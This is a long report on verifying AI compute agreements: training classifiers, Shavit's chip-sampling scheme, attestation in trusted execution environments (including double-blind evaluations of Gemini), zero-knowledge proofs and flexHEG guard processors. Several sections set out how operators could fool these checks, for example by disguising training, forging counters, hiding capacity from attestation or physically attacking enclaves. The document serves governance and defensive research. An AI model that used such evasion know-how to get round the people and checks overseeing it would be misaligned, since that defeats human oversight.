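Compute accounting would be much simpler if a verifier could recognise inference and scientific computing and exclude those hours. Policy papers often cite a classifier as having done this with 95 per cent accuracy, but the experiments behind that figure tested something else. Ansari, for example, describes the result as identifying AI training.

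The data came from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran 3,430 jobs on a university cluster of V100 chips and recorded seven readings from each chip, covering power, temperature, memory and how busy it was. Every job trained a neural network, and the challenge was to identify which of 26 networks, from ten families, it was. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, divided each recording into short windows, took the average or the spread of each, and identified the network with more than 95 per cent accuracy. They split the recordings into training and test sets by chip rather than by job, so chips from the same job could appear in both, which may have inflated the score.

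The data included no other kind of work, so the result cannot show whether a classifier would mistake a weather simulation for training. But it suggests that these simple readings leak private information, because anyone who has them and a catalogue of known networks can often tell which network a customer is using.

Heim, Fist and colleagues cite the 95 per cent figure but doubt it would hold in commercial data centres, where software and hardware vary much more. They also think a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. If five of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were illegal, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would put about 50 innocent customers under suspicion to find those five. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed reliable classification of training, inference and other work as an open question.

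Two studies tested that question in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and read the built-in counters once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. The classifier can use a physical difference between workloads, since training takes about three times as many operations as inference for the same text.

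Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to disguise training as other work and improving the classifier in response. The classifier caught more than 90 per cent of disguised jobs on average, even when the type of disguise was new to it. It caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the hardest disguises, which came from an opponent who had studied the classifier. These results are encouraging for cloud companies, but Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they do not help with an owner who can forge the counters.

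Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The operator cannot fake this signal in software and has to change the computation itself. The disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, and the most successful one often worked until they added another detection rule. Nobody yet knows how well this would work on a cluster of thousands of chips. The regulator would also need equipment inside the data centre, probably with staff to watch it, which is a lot to ask of a rival state. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected classification from power readings to be difficult against a government determined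 to cheat, and the new experiments were not run against an opponent with a government's resources.

The probe could also be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a network's design and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal routing. But their classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the recording rate 256-fold. A much slower probe should reveal less, though how much less would have to be measured. Another safeguard is to classify the signals next to the chip and send out only the label. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends collecting the measurements in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that its operator cannot read.

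### Shavit's sampling scheme

Shavit's 2023 proposal uses traces of the training itself instead of power or counters. A large model is too big for one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of its weights, which change at every step. A copy of that piece is evidence of what the chip was doing at that moment. To keep the weights secret, the chip records only a fingerprint, or hash, of them: a short string that matches the original data and, for practical purposes, nothing else. The scheme works as follows:

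1. At random moments, the chip's built-in control software pauses it, saves a copy of the weights to the owner's storage and records the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. It gives the verifier only fingerprints of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry. They check each one's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its stored fingerprints.
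4. The developer matches each fingerprint to a transcript and loads that transcript into a trusted cluster, a group of isolated computers that both sides have inspected. The cluster retrains the model for a few short stretches, checks that the results are close to the recorded ones, and reports whether the run obeyed the rule.

The random timing prevents the developer from loading dummy weights just before a recording. The results need only match approximately because small hardware differences make exact repetition unlikely.

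Inspectors do not have to visit every chip. If a share *q* of the chips hold incriminating fingerprints, the chance that *n* random inspections miss all of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To succeed with probability *p*, they need

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

For example, suppose the limit is 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute used to train Google's PaLM model, and a company has 100,000 H100s. If it trains a model for twice as long as the limit allows, the illegal half of the run will occupy about 990 chips for 30 days. With a recording every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the 990 will hold at least one fingerprint from that half, which makes *q* about 0.94 per cent. Having a 90 per cent chance of catching the company then requires about 245 inspections a month, or 3,000 a year. For a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Shavit's figure is 60 a year. The guarantee covers only runs of at least double the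 limit, because fingerprints from the first half of a run come from a model that was still legal.

Shavit estimated that finding a 10²⁵ FLOP run anywhere among ten million chips would take about 232 inspectors, if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has more than ten million AI chips, and doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the number of inspections needed. Raising the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP would cut inspections to about a tenth.

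In this scheme the verifier sees the registry, the fingerprints and the final verdict, while the developer's secrets go only into the trusted cluster. But the developer has to keep transcripts of small training runs too, because the verifier cannot tell the size of a run from its fingerprint. Each saved copy of a big model's weights can take up terabytes.

Shavit acknowledged three gaps in the proposal. No one had a proven way to tell a genuine transcript from a carefully forged one, and researchers had already fooled earlier methods of this kind. The chip's software could not reliably distinguish training from jobs such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay outside the system. Rival states would also need to agree on a cluster that both trusted with their most valuable models.

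### What later work has added

Baker and colleagues keep the partial retraining but replace the fingerprints on chips with power meters. Retraining confirms that the declared jobs are real, and the meters show whether the chips could have run any others. Operators could add the meters to chips they already own, whereas Shavit's version needs chips that can prove which control software they are running. Baker and colleagues still list detecting forged code and data as an unsolved problem.

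Other researchers have worked on the transcripts for commercial or scientific reasons. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The contractor commits to a record of the whole run, a committee repeats randomly chosen stretches, and the contractor gets paid only if every repeated stretch matches the record. But the customer publishes the data and training method in advance, so the design does not offer the secrecy that a frontier developer would want.

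To help scientists trust each other's results, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, fingerprint the weights at every update and repeat a few updates at random. In their largest test, on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19 per cent to the running time. That is good evidence that developers can keep detailed records without slowing training too much, but the fast version of the method relies on the trainer being unable to copy or alter a scrambled program on its own machine. A government laboratory would have a good chance of doing so. A certificate for one run also can't rule out a second run that the developer never declared. Shavit's chip inspections were meant to rule out such runs.

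Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster. They let a prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow for training, citing just under a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters. Proofs for running a trained model have advanced much further. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a system that handles the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens (word fragments) per second on one H100.

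### Adding up without showing the parts

A company may be willing to disclose its total compute but not how it divides the work among its data centres. An existing cryptographic technique called secure aggregation can calculate such a total without collecting the individual figures. *PBM-VFL* (2025), a paper on training models with private data, describes a standard version. Each pair of participants shares a secret random number, which one adds to its own figure and the other subtracts.

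Suppose sites A, B and C have used 4, 7 and 2 units of compute. A and B share the number 5, A and C share 3, and B and C share 8.

- A sends 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
- B sends 7 − 5 + 8 = 10.
- C sends 2 − 3 − 8 = −9.

The verifier adds 12, 10 and −9 to get 13, which is the true total because the random numbers cancel out. In a real system, the random numbers come from a range so large that a masked figure reveals nothing about the original. The calculation also takes little computing. In *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (Stevens, Near and Skalka, 2022), the central server needed less than half a second of computing to add up far longer lists of numbers from large groups.

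No published system appears to do this for AI compute. *Verifiable Sustainability in Data Centers* (2023) comes closest, suggesting a similar way to total carbon footprints across sites, but only as a plausible approach.

The main obstacle is probably false reporting rather than arithmetic, because the masks conceal false figures as well as true ones. The verifier would need meters that sign their readings, and proof that each site had entered the signed number. Cryptographic commitments could help, because they fix a figure without revealing it and some kinds can be added together. A company could commit to each site's reading and reveal only the sum, while inspectors visited one site at random to compare its commitment with its meter.

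A private total is also unsuitable for some agreements. If only the United States and China took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. With three participants, two could combine their figures to work out the third's. An industry-wide total of 13 units could also be one large training run or 13 small ones, so it could not be used to enforce a limit on any single run. A private total is probably most useful within one company, where it would hide the role of each site.

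### What a total gives away

Even a developer's total compute can be a trade secret. If a developer's reported compute rose from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month to 10²⁶ for three months and then fell back, rivals would guess that the developer had just trained a model with roughly 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would release it soon. They could bring forward their own launch or start a larger training run. If the increase lasted only three weeks, they might suspect a failed run. After the release, they could compare the model's abilities with the compute and see whether the developer had found a more efficient way to train.

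Real totals are less clear because they also include experiments and inference. Using a classifier to separate out the training would remove much of this ambiguity. The inference total would also be sensitive, since it would show how quickly demand for a company's products was growing.

For states, the same numbers could reveal a military project. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure, a general problem that Harack, Trager and colleagues call a "transparency-security tradeoff" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Reporting in broad bands would reveal less, as would a yes-or-no answer about whether the total was below a limit. Warnings at set fractions of a threshold would still reveal sensitive information, because a regulator who learns that a developer has passed the halfway mark also learns that a large run may be under way.

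Delaying reports protects a developer's release schedule better than anything else, but the verifier loses the chance to intervene. An annual total would arrive too late to stop a run that takes 96 days. A developer could commit to its compute figures each week and reveal them only after the model's release. The verifier would then know that nobody had altered the figures, but would learn of a forbidden run only after it had finished.

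## Attestation that reveals little about the work

To check that a company ran a required safety test, or that it tested the same model it later sold, a verifier needs evidence about which software a computer ran. A total of the company's compute, however accurate, can't provide this. An attestation, which is a signed statement from a chip about its identity or its software, can provide it without giving the verifier the company's data. Most proposals rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip. Chipmakers already sell TEEs to cloud companies as "confidential computing", which lets a customer such as a bank rent a server without having to trust its owner.

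### How a trusted execution environment works

Designs vary between manufacturers, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describe the same basic sequence:

1. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
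2. As the machine starts, the chip measures each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application. Measuring means recording the layer's hash before the layer runs.
3. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the TEE keeps in memory. The key disappears when the TEE shuts down.
4. A remote checker sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the measurements.
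5. The checker follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's own, then compares the measurements with the ones it expected.

The measurements build on each other:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

A program can add to the record but cannot erase the evidence of what started before it. Changing a single character of the operating system produces a completely different final value.

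The attested measurement is of little use until someone can link it to readable source code. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same measurement. If a company secretly substitutes another version, a single honest outsider can expose the mismatch by rebuilding the code.

The report also includes a public key that the TEE generated when it started. Anyone who encrypts data with that key knows that only the software identified in the report can read it. The operator still controls the power and the network, and can see when data arrives and how much.

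AI models mostly run on accelerators rather than on the main processor, so the protection has to cover both. Nvidia's H100 has its own key and produces its own report. The main processor's TEE can check that report and encrypt the traffic between the two chips. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5 per cent.

### Proving that a safety test ran

Suppose an agreement requires developers to test each new model for its willingness to help with biological weapons. A panel of experts has written 1,000 questions and published a cryptographic hash of them. The panel keeps the questions secret because they could help someone build a weapon, and because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. The developer refuses to hand over the model's weights. A foreign regulator has to check the test without seeing the questions or the weights.

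1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a fingerprint of the weights that begins 7c41.
2. The developer starts a TEE containing an open-source testing program that everyone has agreed on.
3. The developer, the panel and the regulator each send a random number, receive a signed report, and confirm that a genuine chip has loaded the agreed program.
4. The developer encrypts the weights, and the panel encrypts the questions, so that only this TEE can read them.
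5. The program calculates the fingerprint of each file and stops if either differs from the published one. If both match, it puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and signs a short statement: test a93f, model 7c41, 12 harmful answers out of 1,000.
6. The regulator checks the signature, and the TEE erases its memory and shuts down.

The regulator has learned two fingerprints and a score. If even the score is too sensitive, the program could release only "pass" or "fail".

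If the model's answers vary at random, the developer could still cheat by running the test fifty times and submitting the best result, so the program has to fix the random choices in advance. The developer could also pass the test with model 7c41 and sell a different one. To prevent this, the servers that answer customers would need to attest that they have loaded 7c41 too.

### What the signature leaves open

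A valid report shows which code the TEE loaded, but not whether that code is harmless. An approved program might contain a bug or send a copy of every question to another server, and the chip would still sign a valid report. Someone has to read the source code to find such problems, which is difficult when parts of it are trade secrets.

The measurement can also be incomplete. Gloria Z notes that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it heavily emphasised settings that affected the program's behaviour but were missing from the measurement. An operator could change such a setting and still produce a perfect report. An attacker who breaks into the operating system after it starts can also alter programs that the chip has already measured.

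The attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, on an attack in which a user's software checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

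The most serious gap for compute governance is that a report covers only one TEE, not the rest of the data centre. An operator could run the approved program in one TEE and a forbidden job in another on the same machine, or on chips that never attest. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, whose operator hides 1 per cent of the capacity. The hidden part would perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute also ran the fellowship that produced her essay.

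Attestation therefore has to be combined with some kind of compute accounting, and the two can conflict. Gloria Z points to the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which used a processor's performance counters to work out secrets inside a TEE. A verifier might want to read the same sort of counters to check that no work was missing.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, piloted a joint evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server for their own files, and OpenMined's PySyft software connected both servers to an H100 with a TEE on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each side also provided a mock version of its files. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions,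 and the TEE received the actual model and questions only after both organisations had reviewed and approved the code.

The pilot used stand-ins for real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly years before, and the test data was five rows from a public set of biology questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96 per cent of the time, agreeing what to run. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture from the outside researcher.

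Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that this approach "could be applied at scale today". The 2024 pilot is weak evidence for that. It showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but neither had anything to lose if the protection failed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not achieve its central aim of protecting real confidential files.

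A second trial did use real secrets. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, an institute that works on independent AI audits, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

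Both sides in such a test may want to hide code as well as data. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Those functions can multiply matrices, for example, but cannot send anything out of the TEE. In practice, Gemini relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them all would have taken too much engineering. Nobody could inspect or approve the whole program, but AVERI agreed to go ahead.

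AVERI had to trust Google in other ways. The TEE ran in Google's cloud, Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system because that required private signing keys. A TEE is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Google also owned the model under test, so it had more reason than most cloud providers to look inside the TEE. Nothing suggests that it did, but a suspicious foreign government would want someone else to run the cloud and check the attestation reports.

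The trial used a small Gemini model on a single H100. Larger models need many chips, each with its own report, and the timing of traffic between the chips can leak information. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters next.

### Private AI services

Consumer products have tested attestation on a much larger scale. Gloria Z describes private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, that work in similar ways. Before sending a question, the app requests an attestation from the server and checks it. It then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so even the company running the service should be unable to read the conversation. Publishing the source code or a public log of every software release lets outsiders check what the TEE is running, and makes it harder to secretly give one user a different version.

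Microsoft's confidential inference service comes closer to what a regulator would need. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). Anyone can check the service against this policy. Checking a service against a similar list could show that model 7c41 was the one answering customers.

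Customers already pay for the privacy protections in these services. Gloria Z argues that regulators could build on the services instead of asking companies to install something new. An inspector could request the same attestation that a phone requests. The approved software could include a safety filter and a log of how much compute each request used, and the inspector would confirm that the filter was in place without reading anyone's messages. Her argument is a good answer to the claim that preventing misuse requires mass surveillance, at least for companies that want to cooperate.

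Some of these designs could also become an off switch. Anthropic has described a system in which a key server determines which machines are trustworthy enough to decrypt sensitive data. The company is exploring versions in which outside parties check the code and run independent key servers, and has suggested that a model might one day need a safety classifier's signature before it could run. Outside key holders would make Anthropic's promises more credible, but whoever controls the keys can also withhold them.

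### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model's secret weights without relying on a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and its computer produces a proof that the answer follows from them. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. The obstacle has always been the amount of computation needed to produce the proof.

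The time needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. In *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, Solberg (2026) reports that FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion parameters at roughly 111 tokens per second on one H100. Each proof is about 19 megabytes.

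This still has far more overhead than a TEE. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts it at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process the same prompt. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

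A verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers rather than all of them. If proving an answer costs 93 times as much as producing it, proving one in a thousand would add about 9 per cent to the total cost. If a company secretly used another model for a tenth of its answers, 44 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of those answers (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). The company must not know in advance which answers the verifier will choose.

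The proofs from FlashProve and Sable also don't cover exactly what companies normally run, because both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the original in 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept that the proof covered a slightly different model. Song's alternative checks samples of the original computation, allowing a margin for rounding errors, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work in a category and still pass.

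Faster methods reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then shows the verifier the weights and intermediate values along a randomly chosen path through the network. A company might accept this for a few checks, but repeated checks would gradually expose the model.

For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token sample, for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. At the slowest speed, the same hardware would need about 8,000 years to prove every step of training on a trillion tokens. Proofs of frontier training will therefore have to cover only a sample of the steps for some time.

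Even if zero-knowledge proofs took no time or computation to produce, they could not replace a TEE in the weapons test, because the computer that produces the proof needs access to all the inputs. A proof produced by the developer would hide the weights from the regulator, but the developer would see the panel's questions. Like attestation, a proof also doesn't cover chips that the prover did not mention. Proofs would be most useful where the verifier distrusts the manufacturer and the developer is allowed to see the test.

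### When the operator can open the server

A TEE protects its contents only while nobody obtains the chip's keys or interferes with its memory, and researchers with physical access to servers have defeated commercial TEEs several times. In September 2026, for example, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) covered an attack on current Intel and AMD products by researchers who controlled the server and had attached a device to its memory.

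Intel and AMD responded to similar attacks in 2025 by saying that their products were not designed to resist this kind of physical tampering. That is reasonable for cloud customers, since a TEE is mainly meant to keep out other software and prying administrators, and a cloud company can use locked cages and cameras to stop a rogue employee. But a treaty needs stronger protection, because the inspected party owns the building and could spend months working on the chips in private. If that party extracted one chip's signing key, it could sign false reports about any software it liked.

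AMD has since announced some physical protection. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that the company is building a defence into the back of the silicon. But the defence apparently applies to its Versal line of reprogrammable chips, not to the server processors that run confidential computing. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proofing, both on the chip and around the server, among the problems that still need research.

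### Auditing the hardware

Gloria Z thinks most weaknesses in TEEs can be fixed with enough effort. Engineers can patch bugs, add missing settings to the measurements and publish their code. She thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Anyone can check open-source software by rebuilding it and comparing the result, but they can't check a chip this way. The buyer has to trust that the manufacturer designed the TEE correctly, that the factory followed the design, and that nobody kept a copy of the keys.

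The hardest requirement to accept is trust in whoever controls the manufacturer's certifying key. Anyone with that key can create a valid identity for a chip that does not exist and use it to sign a report about any program. A government that obtained the key, by law or by theft, could produce flawless evidence of compliance without running the approved software.

Trask and colleagues accept that users must trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers of a TEE, whose code is closed. They point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use them to target one victim. This is reassuring for a company worried about its cloud provider but much less so for a state, because an intelligence agency might welcome a weakness present in every chip.

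Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies. If China had to check American data centres through these companies' chips, it would worry that Washington could obtain the keys and forge the reports. If the United States used the chips to check Chinese data centres, Chinese engineers could physically attack them, and Beijing would suspect the hardware of spying for Washington, as it already does with tracked chips. If Huawei made the chips instead, the United States would have the same suspicions about China. Harack concludes that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but that it would be unwise to rely on it against a determined effort by either country.

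Open chip designs would help. Gloria Z cites OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, projects that publish designs for security chips or components, some of which are already in commercial products. But publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. According to Baker and colleagues, checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published design is an open problem.

Even with a reliable scan, inspectors would have to choose chips at random, and the usual scanning methods destroy the chip layer by layer. If 1 per cent of the chips in a shipment had altered circuits, inspectors would need to scan about 230 for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. At the H100's launch price, those chips would cost nearly $8 million. A large country could afford this, but it would offer little protection against a cheat who needed only a handful of altered chips.

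Attestation could also avoid depending on a single manufacturer's signature. Gloria Z suggests involving more keys so that no one holder could forge a report alone. Keys could also come from tiny physical variations in each chip, so the manufacturer would have no list of secrets to protect. A second signature makes forgery harder, but if the second signer sees only data from the first chip, it can sign the same false report.

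States that distrust each other's chips may therefore do better to check the work outside those chips. Harack suggests running the computations on hardware that generates cryptographic commitments, then using those commitments to check the work in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Baker and colleagues also favour separate devices that both sides have vetted. These could be added to existing AI chips, and neither side would have to trust everything inside the chip.

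## Separate processors that enforce agreed rules

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the best-developed proposal for a separate device that both sides could vet. A small guarantee processor sits beside an AI chip, and a sealed case protects both. The guarantee processor reads the data going in and out of the AI chip, checks it against an agreed rule and signs the result. It can also block work that breaks the rule. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, devised the concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study to develop it.

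### The parts of a flexHEG

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour putting the guarantee processor on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. Everything the AI chip receives passes through the guarantee processor, so the operator can't run one job while showing the processor another. The guarantee processor's design also depends little on how the AI chip works inside, so it could enforce rules on a chip whose maker the verifier distrusts.

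The easiest place to add an interlock may be the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Some operators already replace these cards with their own, and modern ones contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. But chips in the same rack often exchange data over separate links that bypass the card. The card can compensate by reading an AI chip's memory directly, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake those readings.

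The case has to stop the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor or extracting its signing key. If the device only reports, a tamper-evident case is enough, because inspectors can find the damage later. A device that enforces a rule needs a case that reacts immediately, or the owner could break in and train a forbidden model before inspectors arrived. One method is to run a fine conducting mesh through the walls and measure its electrical properties. Cutting the mesh changes the reading, which causes the device to erase its keys. The device could also destroy the AI chip, for example by releasing a stored charge into it. The tamper detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

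The guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip and contains none of its trade secrets, so its designers could publish the whole design. Inspectors would still have to check that the factory had followed it, as with any chip that signs attestations. As a further safeguard, Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer.

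The rules are software, and the device accepts a new version only if enough approved parties have signed it. The signatories could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. An owner could decline to install a stricter rule, so the device may also need a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version. The AI chip stops working without a current licence.

### Following a limit on training compute

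Suppose an agreement forbids training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer has 100,000 H100s with flexHEGs. Petrie and Aarne's method of counting works like this:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to erase its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets a counter to zero.
2. While the chip works, the guarantee processor counts its operations, using the chip's built-in counters, the instructions it receives or its power use.
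3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log. This lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data and how many operations each has done.
4. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of all the counts is an upper limit on the compute behind anything the chip now holds. When the sum reaches 10²⁶, the guarantee processor halts the work.

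By then, each chip would have performed about 10²¹ FLOP.

The log lists chips separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for A and B add up to the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log for a million chips would take only 30 megabytes.

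A developer could try to reset the count by moving a half-trained model out of the cluster and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could record a hash of all incoming data and require either an auditor's approval or proof that the data was at least three months old. Building a 10²⁷ FLOP model out of ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would then involve nine three-month waits, or 27 months in total. An honest developer with fresh data would also have to wait or pay for the audit. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter without these checks up to a cumulative limit.

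Limits are harder to enforce on models that a developer trains separately and then uses together. Some AI systems contain several networks that each handle a different share of the inputs. If a developer trained five such networks with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and no data passed between them, every count would stay below the limit, although the whole system used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests adjusting limits to allow for this, or having developers report basic facts about their training runs. Such reporting would give up some of the privacy that the hardware was meant to protect.

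### How a device that reads everything can reveal little

A rival would learn a lot from a log of which chips worked together and how much each one did, but the log doesn't have to leave the cluster. The guarantee processors can combine their records into less and less detailed statements. For example, "chips A, B and C contributed 3, 4 and 2 units to this model" becomes "this model took 9 units", and then "this model took fewer than 10 units". The verifier needs only the last statement and a signature. If the device enforces the limit itself, the verifier may not need either.

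This works only if the rule is precise enough for a machine to check, such as a compute limit. A requirement that a model be "safe" is too vague. The chip also can't detect what people will do with its output. If an AI model searches a program for security flaws, the computation is the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them. For rules like these, a person may have to examine detailed records, perhaps in a controlled room from which they can't remove anything.

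How much outsiders learn also depends on the processors' settings. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor needs encryption keys for the chips it will communicate with. It can look them up in a local table, which reveals nothing to outsiders, or it can be required to ask an outside authority for permission, which shows that authority how the cluster is arranged before any work begins. Petrie and Aarne offer both options and consider the second potentially useful for transparency between states.

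Dalrymple's original plan was much stricter. The device would enforce its rules without sending anything to an authority, and nobody would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also prevent future updates from adding surveillance. In the 2025 study, he and his co-authors concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least for early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" so precisely that permanent firmware could detect one in any future update. The privacy of a realistic flexHEG therefore depends partly on whoever can approve its updates. New hardware would also need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations.

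### Offline licensing and embedded blocks

Offline licensing is a simpler design that does not examine the workload. A chip needs a fresh signed permit to keep running. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority by any means, including a storage device carried by hand. The authority signs a permit that is valid only for that number. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid permit drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock with a licence.

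*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes adding offline licensing to AI chips through a firmware update. The chips would have to reject altered firmware and older versions that lack the licensing restriction. An attacker with physical access might get around this by disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. Owners could also stockpile licenses and keep running their chips for some time after the authority stopped issuing them. One remedy is to have each chip attest to how many licenses it has used, which adds some reporting to a design that otherwise needs very little.

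*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small locks, called security blocks, across a chip, because a single lock would give an attacker just one target. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right. It has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid permit, and falls by one with every operation the block authorises. While the allowance is zero, the block does not perform its function and the chip's calculations go wrong. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

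To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The features of a modern AI chip are smaller than most circuit-editing tools can resolve. The blocks store only a public key, which can check a permit but not create one, so the chip contains no secret to steal. Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government is a more ambitious goal, because a government might have influenced the chip's design or might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

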